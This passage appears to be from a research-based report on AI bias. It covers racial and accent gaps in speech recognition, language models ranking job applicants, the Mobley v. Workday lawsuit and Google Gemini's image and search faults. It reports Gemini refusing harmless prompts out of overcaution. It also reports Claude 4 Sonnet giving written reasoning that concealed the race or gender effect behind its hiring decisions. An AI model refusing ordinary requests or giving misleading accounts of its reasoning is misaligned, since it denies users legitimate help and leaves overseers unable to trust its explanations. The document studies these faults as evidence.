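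Wav2Vec2-large, which Meta released in 2020, is the oldest model in the table, and Qwen3-ASR 1.7B is one of the newest. The newer model's error rate was 33 percentage points lower for Black speakers and 23.5 points lower for white speakers, so the difference between the groups shrank from 15.3 to 5.7 points. But the ratio of Black speakers' error rate to white speakers' rose from 1.6 to 3.0, because white speakers' error rate fell by a larger proportion (89%, compared with 80%).

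The difference and the ratio between the two groups' error rates are both correct, but they are useful for different purposes. In a 1,000-word recording, Wav2Vec2-large would make about 416 errors for a Black speaker and 263 for a white speaker, while Qwen3-ASR would make about 85 and 28. Someone correcting the Qwen3-ASR transcripts would have about 57 more errors to fix for the Black speaker, and the difference is the better measure of that extra work. The ratio better shows whether errors fell by the same proportion for both groups.

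A ratio can mislead when errors are rare. The newer model gets roughly 97% of white speakers' words right and 92% of Black speakers' words, a ratio of only about 1.06. The ratio can also be low when a model is inaccurate for every group. Wav2Vec2-large had the smallest ratio between the worst and best of the seven ethnic groups in the study, but it got about one word in four wrong even for white speakers. Ginjala and colleagues call this "low-accuracy parity" and recommend reporting each group's error rate as well as the relative gap.

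The measured gap also depends on which groups are compared. Whisper-large-v3's error rates for Black and white speakers are too close to be sure they differ, but the rate for the worst group is 3.1 times the rate for the best group, Asian speakers, which was only 3.3%.

This choice affects one of the study's main conclusions. The newest systems pass the audio to a language model trained on text that contains little African American English, so they might favour standard English. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that these systems do not widen racial gaps, partly because one of them, Granite-Speech 8B, had the smallest ratio between the worst and best groups of any model except Wav2Vec2-large.

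Between Black and white speakers alone, however, all five systems built on language models had a larger gap in errors than Whisper-medium and Whisper-large-v3, both in points and as a ratio. Four of the five also made more errors on Black speakers than Whisper-large-v3 did. The systems also differ in their audio training, so the language models may not be the cause.

These figures are not comparable with the 35% and 19% from 2020, because sentences read aloud are easier to transcribe than conversation. Quiet recordings can also make a system look fairer than it would be in everyday use. When the researchers added background noise to another set of recordings, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell slightly for Canadian accents, from 4.6% to 3.9%.

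### Pronunciation, grammar and invented words

In 2020, speech recognition systems generally combined an acoustic model, which links sounds to words, with a language model. Koenecke and colleagues investigated which of the two caused the racial gap. The systems' vocabularies contained at least 98% of the words either group used. The companies' language models were secret, so the team used GPT-2 and two similar models as stand-ins. On average, the Black speakers' sentences were easier for all three models to predict, possibly because those speakers used fewer different words.

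The team then compared identical short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", spoken by Black and white people of the same gender and about the same age. Most of the systems still had error rates about twice as high for Black speakers. Microsoft's error rate, for example, was 13% for Black speakers and 7% for white speakers. Because the words were the same, this suggests that the gap came from how the acoustic models handled pronunciation and rhythm. The team thought the companies had probably trained these models on too little speech by Black people.

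Error rates also rose with the number of dialect features in a person's speech. A linguist counted features of African American English in 150 clips. The average was 0.05 features per word in Rochester, New York, 0.09 in Washington, DC, and 0.19 in Princeville, a small town in North Carolina. Median error rates rose in the same order, from 20% to 31% to 38%. The rate in Rochester was close to those at the two Californian sites where the white speakers lived (15% and 18%).

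Mojarad and Tang looked more closely at two of these features. The first was reducing consonant clusters, as when "test" becomes "tes'" or "cold" becomes "col'", which speakers of many kinds of English do to some extent. The second was omitting "is" or "are", as in the earlier example "She happy". The researchers tested five systems, including two versions of Wav2Vec2 and the smallest English version of Whisper, on 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers from the archive that supplied the 2020 study's interviews with Black Americans.

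Leaving out "is" or "are" had a larger effect on an utterance's word error rate than a reduced cluster, which mainly made the software mistake the word that contained it. The researchers also asked whether the two features compound each other, since software uses neighbouring words to guess an unclear one and one mistake might lead to another. They found that the effects simply add. For example, if a reduced cluster raised an utterance's error rate by 2 points and a missing "is" raised it by 6, both together would raise it by about 8.

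The researchers could not rule out moderate compounding, and their labels for consonant clusters were unreliable. They used software to label whether a speaker had dropped a consonant, and two people checked 2,714 cases. The software's labels matched one person's 64% of the time and the other's 41%, while the two people agreed with each other only 60% of the time. Wrong labels mix full clusters with reduced ones, so the true effect of reduction could be larger than the study found.

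Larger or better-trained versions of the same system made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors linked to each feature did not consistently decrease. Mojarad and Tang therefore recommend training that targets specific features. None of the five systems was close to the best available in 2026, so newer ones might handle these features better.

Training a system further on a dialect can narrow the gap, which suggests that a lack of training audio is part of the cause. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) used a classifier to find recordings in the dialect and trained a system on them. This cut the system's error rate on African American English by 7.7% and the gap with mainstream American English by 38.9%, both in relative terms.

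The newest version of a system can also have a fault that mainly affects one accent. On 511 recordings of Indian-accented English, Whisper-large-v3 had a word error rate of 19.0%, slightly worse than the 17.6% of the much smaller Whisper-small. Ginjala and colleagues found that half of the larger model's errors were added words. It changed "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" to "perhaps we should just go and see what happens" and turned another sentence into an endlessly repeated "the 1st day of". For Indian accents, the added words equaled 9.6% of the words spoken, compared with about 1% for American accents.

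A single loop can add dozens of words, so a few bad transcripts may account for much of that 9.6%. Word error rate does not distinguish loops from fluent inventions, which are arguably more dangerous because a reader has no reason to suspect them.

### Poor recordings and human listeners

The Princeville interviews had the highest error rates in the 2020 study, but they were also the only ones recorded on cassette tape. Koenecke and colleagues thought the tapes were unlikely to affect their main results. In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) tested whether recording quality mattered, using a professionally recorded documentary in which Black residents of Princeville give similar interviews. Whisper's word error rate was 56% on clips from the taped interviews and 29% on 316 utterances from the film. It was 25% to 27%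 for two communities in Georgia where interviewers had used digital recorders.

The two possible causes are confounded, meaning that they vary together and their effects are hard to separate. The film is not a perfect control, since its makers may have picked people who spoke clearly. Princeville's language was also unusual. Text models trained on interviews from other places generally predicted the Princeville transcripts worst. Both the tape and the dialect probably contributed to the errors.

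The same study suggests that extra training may not carry over to new recordings. Training Whisper on the archive's interviews reduced its average error rate on them from 34% to 27%, but raised its error rate on the Princeville film from 29% to 82%.

Cassette tape cannot explain the whole racial gap in the 2020 study. Only 21 of the 73 Black speakers came from Princeville, and the error rate was also high in Washington, where the interviewers used digital equipment. Other differences in sound quality may still have contributed. The human transcribers marked something as unintelligible in 16% of the clips in the African American archive and 11% of those in the Californian one.

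*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided much of this problem by using recordings from one region, the Pacific Northwest, made with consistent equipment. All the speakers read the same list of words. Across four commercial systems, the average error rate was 20% for African American speakers, 15% for white speakers, 23% for Mexican American speakers and 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people. Many errors involved vowels, such as writing "cot" for "caught".

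The gap between Black and white speakers was smaller than in the 2020 study, and IBM's system had the same error rate for both groups. With only four speakers in each group, one unusual voice could change the result considerably. The tests date from 2022, so they do not describe current systems. But this study suggests that a gap can persist when the recordings are alike.

In *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026) tested nine recent systems from five companies and three of their own. In most of them, error rates depended more on how well people spoke Dutch, and on severe speech impairment, than on age, gender or region. The researchers infer that ordinary training data covers variation in age, gender and region well. New versions of a company's system did not always reduce the gaps.

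The non-native adults in that study had at most an intermediate level of Dutch, so hesitation and grammatical mistakes may have added to the effect of their accents. The evidence on impairment comes from one man. An earlier Dutch study, *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021), also found a large gap between native and non-native speakers. Children had the highest error rate of the native groups when reading aloud, but it was still about 20 percentage points lower than that of the best-recognized non-native group.

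Some errors may occur because the speech is hard for anyone to understand. *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary comparison of speech recognition systems with native Dutch listeners, using recordings of Dutch children, older Dutch adults and Flemish speakers. The best current systems transcribed the recordings about as well as the listeners did, and sometimes better. The University of Zurich reported in 2025 that some systems had also begun to match British listeners on speech in background noise.

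In the Dutch comparison, the choice of recordings affected the results. Such tests can also be very small. Huisman (2026), a related student thesis on children's speech, used 40 utterances and 20 listeners. Tests in other languages are less encouraging. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) still finds a gap for children and older adults. It includes ten hours of speech from each of these age groups in both English and Chinese.

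A system that matches human listeners can still treat groups unequally. If Dutch listeners find Flemish harder to understand than their own variety, a system that does as well as they do could also serve Flemish speakers worse. Listeners who are unsure of a word can usually ask the speaker to repeat it, while most transcription software guesses.

### What the errors cost people

Speech recognition errors can affect how employers and other organisations judge people. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied software that rates the quality of what tutors say to their students. Based on human transcripts, Black tutors' teaching talk was rated higher than white tutors'. This advantage disappeared with machine transcripts, because the speech recognition system made more errors on Black tutors' speech and the software then rated it inaccurately. Training the system on Black speakers reduced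 the problem but did not remove it.

The people who most need speech recognition can also face high error rates. Aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage, often makes writing and typing difficult, so some people with aphasia rely on speech recognition. Mei and colleagues tested six commercial services in October 2023 and found error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia than for a comparison group. Rev AI, the most accurate service for speakers with aphasia, had an error rate of 12% for them and 6% for the comparison group.

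Error rates do not show how people experience the mistakes. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) found that recognition errors left African American users feeling "othered", as though the technology had been made for someone else. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 regular users of voice technology in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson, including African American, Creole, Caribbean Hispanic and Native American speakers.

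Most participants said that the technology did not take their cultural background into account and that they had to keep adjusting to it. They repeated themselves, exaggerated their pronunciation or switched to a more standard way of speaking. Many recognised that developers had not designed the systems for people like them, yet still blamed themselves when the software failed. Most were also willing to help improve it, for example by contributing recordings.

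The participants were volunteers, some of them from a conference of Black engineers, so they may have had stronger views than most users. The study also had no comparison group of people with standard accents, who get frustrated with voice assistants too. It describes the burden on these users well, but it cannot measure how much heavier it is than other people's.

Because the study included only regular users, it would also have missed people who had given up on the technology. Liang and Wassink cite earlier research in which about 76% of people who found voice assistants too much trouble said they would never go back to them. If the people who give up belong disproportionately to groups with high error rates, a company that learns only from its current users' recordings will collect less and less speech from the groups whose recordings it most needs.

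Accent bias also affects synthetic voices that read text aloud. In *It's not a representation of me*, Michel and colleagues studied two synthetic voice services, Speechify and ElevenLabs. According to Liang and Wassink's summary, users felt unrepresented by voices that did not accommodate the way they speak. Word error rate does not measure this representational harm, because a synthetic voice can pronounce every word clearly in an accent other than the user's.

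## Hiring: language models that rank job applicants

When a language model screens job applications, its associations can keep people from getting interviews, which is an allocative harm. Audits of these models have found bias in different directions. Some older models favoured white and male names, while most recent ones show a small preference for Black and female candidates or no clear preference. Many also disadvantage older applicants. Models can develop biases about groups that do not exist, so web data is not the only source of unfair treatment.

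### The swap test on résumés

Researchers tested employers this way long before they tested AI. In a field experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Those with typically white names had a callback rate of about 9.7%, roughly 50% higher than the 6.5% rate for those with typically Black names. A 2022 study using about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies found a smaller gap, which varied widely between employers.

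In the AI version of this swap test, a language model replaces the employer. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), for example, matches each synthetic résumé to a job advertisement and changes only the applicant's full name. The study uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. Because the rest of the résumé stays the same, any consistent difference in the model's answers must come from the name. A name can also suggest social class or region, so researchers use many names for each group.

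A system can pass this test and still disadvantage a group, because real applicants also differ in their colleges, work histories and ways of writing, and a model may penalise any of these. For instance, a test that changed only names would not detect the bias against African American English that Hofmann and colleagues found.

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) is an influential early audit of three models that turn text into vectors. The models ranked résumés by their similarity to a job description. They favoured white-associated names in 85% of the tests and female-associated names in only 11%.

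### Which names newer models favour

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 chatbot-type models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically white name and the other a typically Black one. Each model read one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering the applicant a phone interview.

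Only pairs with different answers affect the result. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The gap was therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212,

or 2.12 percentage points. If the names had made no difference, the 1,396 disagreements would have split about evenly.

Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no significant gap. Two of the nine gaps could be chance results of testing so many models. Gao and colleagues also compared men's and women's names in 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men, ten models favoured women, and two had no significant gap.

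| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 points in favour of white names | 1.92 points in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.80 points in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points in favour of Black names | 2.12 points in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Not significant | Not significant |

A two-point gap matters more when fewer applicants are accepted. eWeek's *Stanford Study* explains that the US government speaks of adverse impact when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. If a model accepted 50% of white applicants and 47.9% of Black applicants, the ratio would be 96%. With the same gap but rates of 10% and 7.9%, the ratio would be 79%, just under the 80% threshold.

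### Why the audits disagree

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in post-training between generations of models. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, since GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white names, GPT-4o-mini slightly favoured Black names and GPT-5.4-mini favoured neither. But the explanation depends on a single model from 2023, and release dates do not explain all the differences. Of two Llama models that Meta released four months apart in 2024, the smaller favoured Black names by 3.01 points and the larger had no significant racial gap.

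Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested the role of post-training more directly by comparing ten recent models with their base versions, which have had no post-training. Each prompt described a vacancy and two applicants, and the model had to choose one applicant. The researchers wrote ten such prompts for each of 76 occupations, mostly jobs that require a bachelor's degree. They varied one applicant's race, gender and age across eight combinations and ran each resulting prompt 20 times, swapping the order of the applicants halfway through, for a total of 121,600 decisions per model.

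On average, post-training moved the models 1.1 to 1.5 points towards Black and female applicants. The shift on race came largely from Google's Gemma 3, which went from a 7.1-point bias against Black applicants to almost none, and IBM's Granite 4, which went from 6.5 points against them to 1.0 in their favour. Without these two models, the average shift was close to zero. Most of the shift on gender came from Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3, whose bias in favour of women grew from 3.3 to 9.8 points. Post-training can therefore remove or reverse a bias, but not consistently. Gao and colleagues had no base versions to compare, so their explanation for GPT-3.5 Turbo remains untested.

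The form of the question probably matters too. Newsweek's *AI hiring favors women over equally qualified men, study finds* reports a test by the researcher David Rozado, who gave 22 models pairs of identical résumés, one under a man's name and the other under a woman's. All 22 chose the woman more often. As in Bai and colleagues' comparisons, a slight preference can decide a forced choice, but it may not change a yes-or-no answer about a single applicant who is clearly qualified or clearly unqualified.

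A test that compares only men's names with women's can also miss the effect of having a name at all. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) used résumés without names as a control. One Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name, while a Claude model scored a well-qualified applicant higher with either.

None of these explanations alone settles the disagreement. Wilson and Caliskan's models ranked vectors, while GPT-3.5 Turbo answered questions. The results are evidence about those older systems, and an employer using a current model has more reason to check for a preference in the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues consider either preference a failure of equal treatment.

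### Realistic details and a correction inside the model

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that telling a model to ignore race and gender worked in simple tests but often failed once the prompt resembled a real hiring task. They used 111 real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names, and tried four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

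In the simple test, the instructions kept racial gaps close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With the details for Meta, the freely downloadable model Mistral Small 24B went from a gap of 2 points to one of 11 points in favour of Black candidates, even with the same instructions. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever significant bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates.

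Meta's description includes phrases about welcoming different backgrounds, which might have encouraged this preference. When Karvonen and Marks removed those phrases, the gaps stayed about the same size. They also found bias in the same direction when they used details about General Motors and Palantir. Realistic context can therefore explain why some audits find larger gaps than others, but not why older models favoured white or male names.

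Asking the commercial models to write out their reasoning before deciding eliminated the racial gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the race or gender changed. Its written reasoning contained only ordinary comments about qualifications and mentioned neither race nor gender, so a recruiter reading it would have had no sign of the bias.

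Karvonen and Marks then tried to correct the model itself. They recorded a model's activations while it read examples involving different groups. The difference between two groups' average activations gives a direction associated with race or gender. During screening, the program moves each new activation to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u,

where *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction scaled to length 1, and *b* is the midpoint. Suppose that the averages for white and Black candidates were 3 and 1 along this direction, so the midpoint is 2. An activation at 2.8 would move to 2, and so would one at 1.3. The rest of the activation, including whatever it encodes about skills, would stay the same. The program makes this correction in every layer and for every token.

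Across four downloadable models, the correction usually reduced the gaps to below 1 point and always to below 2.5. It also reduced the gap when the researchers replaced the names with membership of a college alumni network. Before the correction, models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Colleges indicate more than race, but the correction came from a separate set of examples about race and gender, so its effect here suggests that the models had inferred race from the college. Deleting names from résumés would not prevent this.

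The correction lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge by less than half a point for two of the models, but by 3.7 points for the smallest, Gemma 3 12B. To use the method, an employer needs access to a model's internal numbers, which companies such as OpenAI do not normally provide. Karvonen and Marks did not test age, disability or other ethnic groups, and most of their prompts lacked a detailed job description. Even if the correction stopped race from affecting a model's decisions, acceptance rates could still differ between groups of real applicants, which would bring measures of fairness into conflict.

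### Older applicants and repeated rejection

Age bias was more consistent than race or gender bias in Bone and colleagues' tests. After post-training, all ten models favoured applicants aged 22 to 35 over those aged 45 to 58, by 1.2 to 12.7 points. This gap was on average 3.6 points larger than in the base versions, and it grew in eight of the ten models. Granite 4 went from no age gap to a 10-point gap.

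The researchers signalled age by changing only the graduation date, so the older and younger applicants had the same job history. A model might therefore have rated the older applicant lower for having achieved less in a longer career. In the earlier ChatGPT experiment, older applicants scored higher, but their résumés could also show more experience. The two results are compatible if a model rates applicants higher for experience and lower for an early graduation date without the experience to match.

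Post-training also made the models better at matching people to jobs. Measures of how well an applicant's skills, degree and past job titles fitted the vacancy accounted for 9.3% of the variation in the base versions' choices and 16.5% after post-training. Race, gender and age together accounted for about 1.5% both before and after. Bone and colleagues examined intermediate versions of OLMo 3 and found that both the age bias and the largest improvement in matching came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage that trains a model on example answers. A developer who skipped that stage to avoid the age bias would also lose much of the improvement in matching.

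Better matching made the models agree more, so more applicants were rejected by nearly all of them. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them in fewer than half of the trials. The base versions excluded 5.6% of applicants this way, and the post-trained versions excluded 17.3%. If each model had chosen at random, the figure would have been about 1.1% (11/1,024). If all ten had always agreed, it would have been about 50%, since one applicant loses each comparison.

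Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications, but the rate was higher for older applicants (20.1%) than for younger ones (14.5%). If companies' models favor the same kinds of applicants, a rejected applicant is less likely to get a different answer from another company's model than from another human recruiter. The figures come from comparing simplified profiles with one competitor at a time, so they do not predict how many real people would be rejected everywhere.

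There is some evidence of repeated rejection in real hiring. Stanford's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) describes an analysis of 4 million applications screened by an AI tool. For many job postings, the tool recommended white candidates at higher rates than Black and Asian candidates. According to eWeek, the tool came from Pymetrics, and 156 employers used it, sharing 42 models. If one employer rejected a candidate, another using the same model was more likely to reject them too.

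These data predate ChatGPT, so they do not show how current language models behave. They also compare real applicants, who differ in more than their names, so a tool that ignored race in a swap test could still produce such gaps if the qualities it rewarded were less common among the Black and Asian applicants.

### Stereotypes about invented groups

The audits so far concern groups that appear in training data. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how models treat groups they have never read about. It adapts a psychology experiment in which people fill jobs in a fictional city. Each of 40 rounds has one vacancy and one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player picks an applicant, learns immediately whether the hire succeeded, and tries to make as many successful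 hires as possible.

The jobs fall into four classes according to how much competence and warmth people associate with them. Doctors, for example, rank high on both and janitors low on both. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player does not know this. Any link between a group and a type of job therefore comes from luck and the player's choices.

The researchers ran 16 models through the game, 30 times for each type of prompt, and compared them with people who had played the original. Their main measure, the stratification index, shows how far each group ended up in particular classes of job:

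SI = 2 − average H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p.

Here *p* is the share of a group's jobs in each of the four classes, and the average is over groups and runs. If a group's jobs are spread evenly over the classes, H is 2 and the index is 0. If they are split equally between two classes, H and the index are both 1. If they are all in one class, the index is 2.

| Player | Stratification index |
|---|---|
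| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with written reasoning | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without written reasoning | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Because 40 hires are too few to come out perfectly even, random assignment does not score zero. The leading models separated the groups more than people did, and newer and larger models generally separated them more than their predecessors. Models with better scores on BBQ, the multiple-choice test of stereotypes, tended to do worse in the game.

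This happens because the models explore too little. Suppose a model hires a Tufa doctor, who succeeds, as nine out of ten hires do. The next time it fills that job or a similar one, it picks a Tufa again, the hire succeeds again, and the model becomes more confident. It seldom tries a Weki doctor, so it never learns that a Weki would have done as well. Wu and colleagues suggest that more capable models draw firmer conclusions from past results, which would explain why they separate the groups more.

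The same groups did not always end up in the same jobs. On a measure of how much the assignments changed between runs, the models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47. This variation is consistent with early luck deciding which group gets which jobs, and it makes hidden associations with the invented names an unlikely explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 without written reasoning scored 0.30, which makes it a partial exception. A fixed preference, perhaps for a name or a position in the list, may partly explain its very high stratification.

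The game makes unfairness too easy because everyone has a 90% success rate. Any strategy yields about 36 successful hires out of 40, so a model loses nothing by repeating its earlier choices. The researchers repeated the game with a 10% success rate, so that most first choices fail and a player has reason to try someone else. Stratification fell, but often stayed above the level of random assignment. With GPT-4o's own estimates of realistic success rates for each job, its index was 0.82, or 0.60 when it reasoned in writing.

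In another version, each group really was best at one class of job, with success rates between 75% and 90%. The researchers afterwards asked two models to name the best group, and the models were right 26% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Some of that failure was unavoidable, because 40 rounds allow only about ten hires in each class, too few to distinguish such similar rates reliably. Doubling the number of rounds did not help.

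Making the models' output more random usually made little difference. Information about individuals helped more. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education reduced the index by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and tattoo shape. General appeals to fairness helped somewhat. Making diversity part of the goal was the most effective change and brought almost every model except Gemini below the level of random assignment. If groups differ in relevant ways, such as education, this change can reduce the number of successful hires.

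The experiment is good evidence that a stereotype need not come from web data, since no web page describes the Weki as poor doctors. Training may still have taught the models to generalise from a few examples, but the content of the bias came from their own decisions. Even perfectly balanced training text would therefore not guarantee that a model treats applicants fairly if it keeps learning from the people it selects. Real employers may wait months to learn whether a hire succeeded, so the effect could be slower or weaker in practice.

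### Mobley v. Workday

Courts have begun to consider who is responsible for automated screening. Workday sells recruitment software and says more than 11,500 organisations use it. Derek Mobley sued the company in February 2023, saying that employers using its software had rejected him for 80 to 100 jobs. His central allegation, as summarised in Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), is that Workday's recommendation system had a disparate impact on applicants because of race, age and disability. A practice has a disparate impact when it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to.

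Workday was not the employer, so Mobley argued that it was liable as the employers' agent. In July 2024 the court refused to dismiss the case. At that stage, as the lawyer Heather Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the court asks only whether the plaintiff would have a claim if everything in the complaint were true. Workday told ITPro that its tools consider only job qualifications and that its customers make the hiring decisions (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*).

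On 16 May 2025, Judge Rita Lin preliminarily certified the age claim as a collective action, which let other applicants aged 40 and over join. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* reports that the group covers people who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations." According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Lin reasoned that shared evidence could show whether the system had a disparate impact, but she did not decide that it had one. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that the standard at this stage is low and that courts examine the evidence more strictly later.

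In March 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere had read the law as Workday does. *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (Miller, 2026) reports that in June she allowed claims under California law, holding that the plaintiffs had "sufficiently alleged" that Workday took part in the conduct from its California headquarters. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal early on the age question, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

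By November 2026, more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs were also seeking nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November, Workday asked the court to reject those classes and break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. The disputed features are Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job posting; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built them with different data and that each customer decides whether to switch them on.

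Workday also argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the case. It says that the data contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. It adds that applicants reported being rejected or hearing nothing both from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. That comparison weakens the applicants' accounts as proof of harm, but it does not show that the features had no effect, because employers reject or ignore many applicants with or without AI.

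The research on language models cannot fill this gap because none of the audits described here tested Workday's three features. A swap test of those features could show whether a graduation date changes an applicant's score, but the plaintiffs would still need evidence about which applicants the software scored and what employers did with the results. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. It is due to hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027, and if it breaks up the collective, the people who joined would have to pursue their age claims individually (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

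## Google's Gemini: invented diversity in 2024, national stereotypes in 2026

Researchers found most of the faults described so far by testing models, but ordinary users were the first to notice two at Google. In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot drew Vikings and German soldiers of 1943 as people of colour. In August 2026, AI answers in Google Search mentioned charm to a woman who said she was alone with an Italian, and gave her police phone numbers when she said she was alone with an Algerian. The first fault came from an attempt to avoid showing a narrow range of faces. The second looks more like an ordinary stereotype, though Google gave a different explanation.

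### Gemini's pictures of people in 2024

Google added picture generation to Gemini, the chatbot formerly called Bard, at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, posts about the results were spreading on X. The Australian Academy of the Humanities lists prompts for America's founding fathers, Vikings, the Pope and German soldiers of 1943 that produced pictures almost exclusively of Black, Asian, Indigenous and other non-white people. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people on Thursday, 22 February.

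Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google's users live all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. Google had therefore tuned the feature to show a range of people, but hadn't accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan said that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or "a Black teacher in a classroom" should produce what the user asked for.

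He did not say whether the tuning meant further training or extra instructions added to users' prompts. Either could fail in this way if it applied to every request that didn't name an ethnicity. "Someone walking a dog" leaves the person's ethnicity open, but the date and the army in "a German soldier in 1943" narrow it a great deal. People tend to leave out what they think is obvious, as the "male nurse" example showed, so a request that doesn't name an ethnicity may still imply one.

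Google had a reason to intervene, since image generators often default to white faces. Critics objected to the result on different grounds. The journalist Mike Solana complained that Gemini had "erased white people from human history" (Solana, in *Google's AI Is an Anti-White Lunatic*), and similar complaints later influenced US rules on ideological neutrality in AI. A news report excerpted in AllSides' *Google Chatbot’s A.I. Images Put People of Color in Nazi-Era Uniforms* (2024) treated the pictures as possible misinformation. *The Gemini Incident Continues*, a commentary on the coverage, argued that people might never learn how much of the failure was accidental and how much was deliberate. Raghavan's account supports some of each, since Google meant to vary the people in its pictures but says it did not mean to rewrite history, though outsiders cannot check this without technical details.

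Google has since restored Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, but a later model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, had nearly the opposite fault. In Balestri's test, nearly everyone in its pictures looked White, which falls well short of the range Raghavan described.

### Warnings about some nationalities in 2026

News reports often used "Gemini" for several products. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* explains that AI Overviews are summaries that appear automatically above ordinary search results and that users cannot turn off. AI Mode is a chatbot-like option within the search engine, and the standalone Gemini chatbot is a separate product. In 2024, Raghavan had recommended Google Search as more reliable than the chatbot for news and contentious topics, but in 2026 the worst answers appeared in Search.

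The first reports concerned searches in English. On 20 August 2026, Tangermann and Christian's *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (2026) followed up a Reddit user's discovery. When the two searched for "I'm alone with an African", the AI Overview advised them to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call emergency services if they felt unsafe. It added that being alone with another person was a concern only if they felt threatened, then repeated the advice to call for help or leave. A search about an Indian gave a similar warning. For a Briton, it advised offering tea and talking about the weather, according to Drecksler's summary of their tests in *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026).

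The story reached a French audience on 23 August, when the comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of two searches. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude* (Saliou, 2026) gives the French wording. For "I am alone with an Italian", the AI Overview recommended enjoying Italian charm, but also trusting one's intuition if one felt unsafe. When the search named an Algerian instead, the second sentence of the answer gave the numbers for the police (17) and for emergency text messages (114), in case the user felt in danger or needed immediate help. Both answers mentioned safety, so the contrast was less complete than some headlines suggested.

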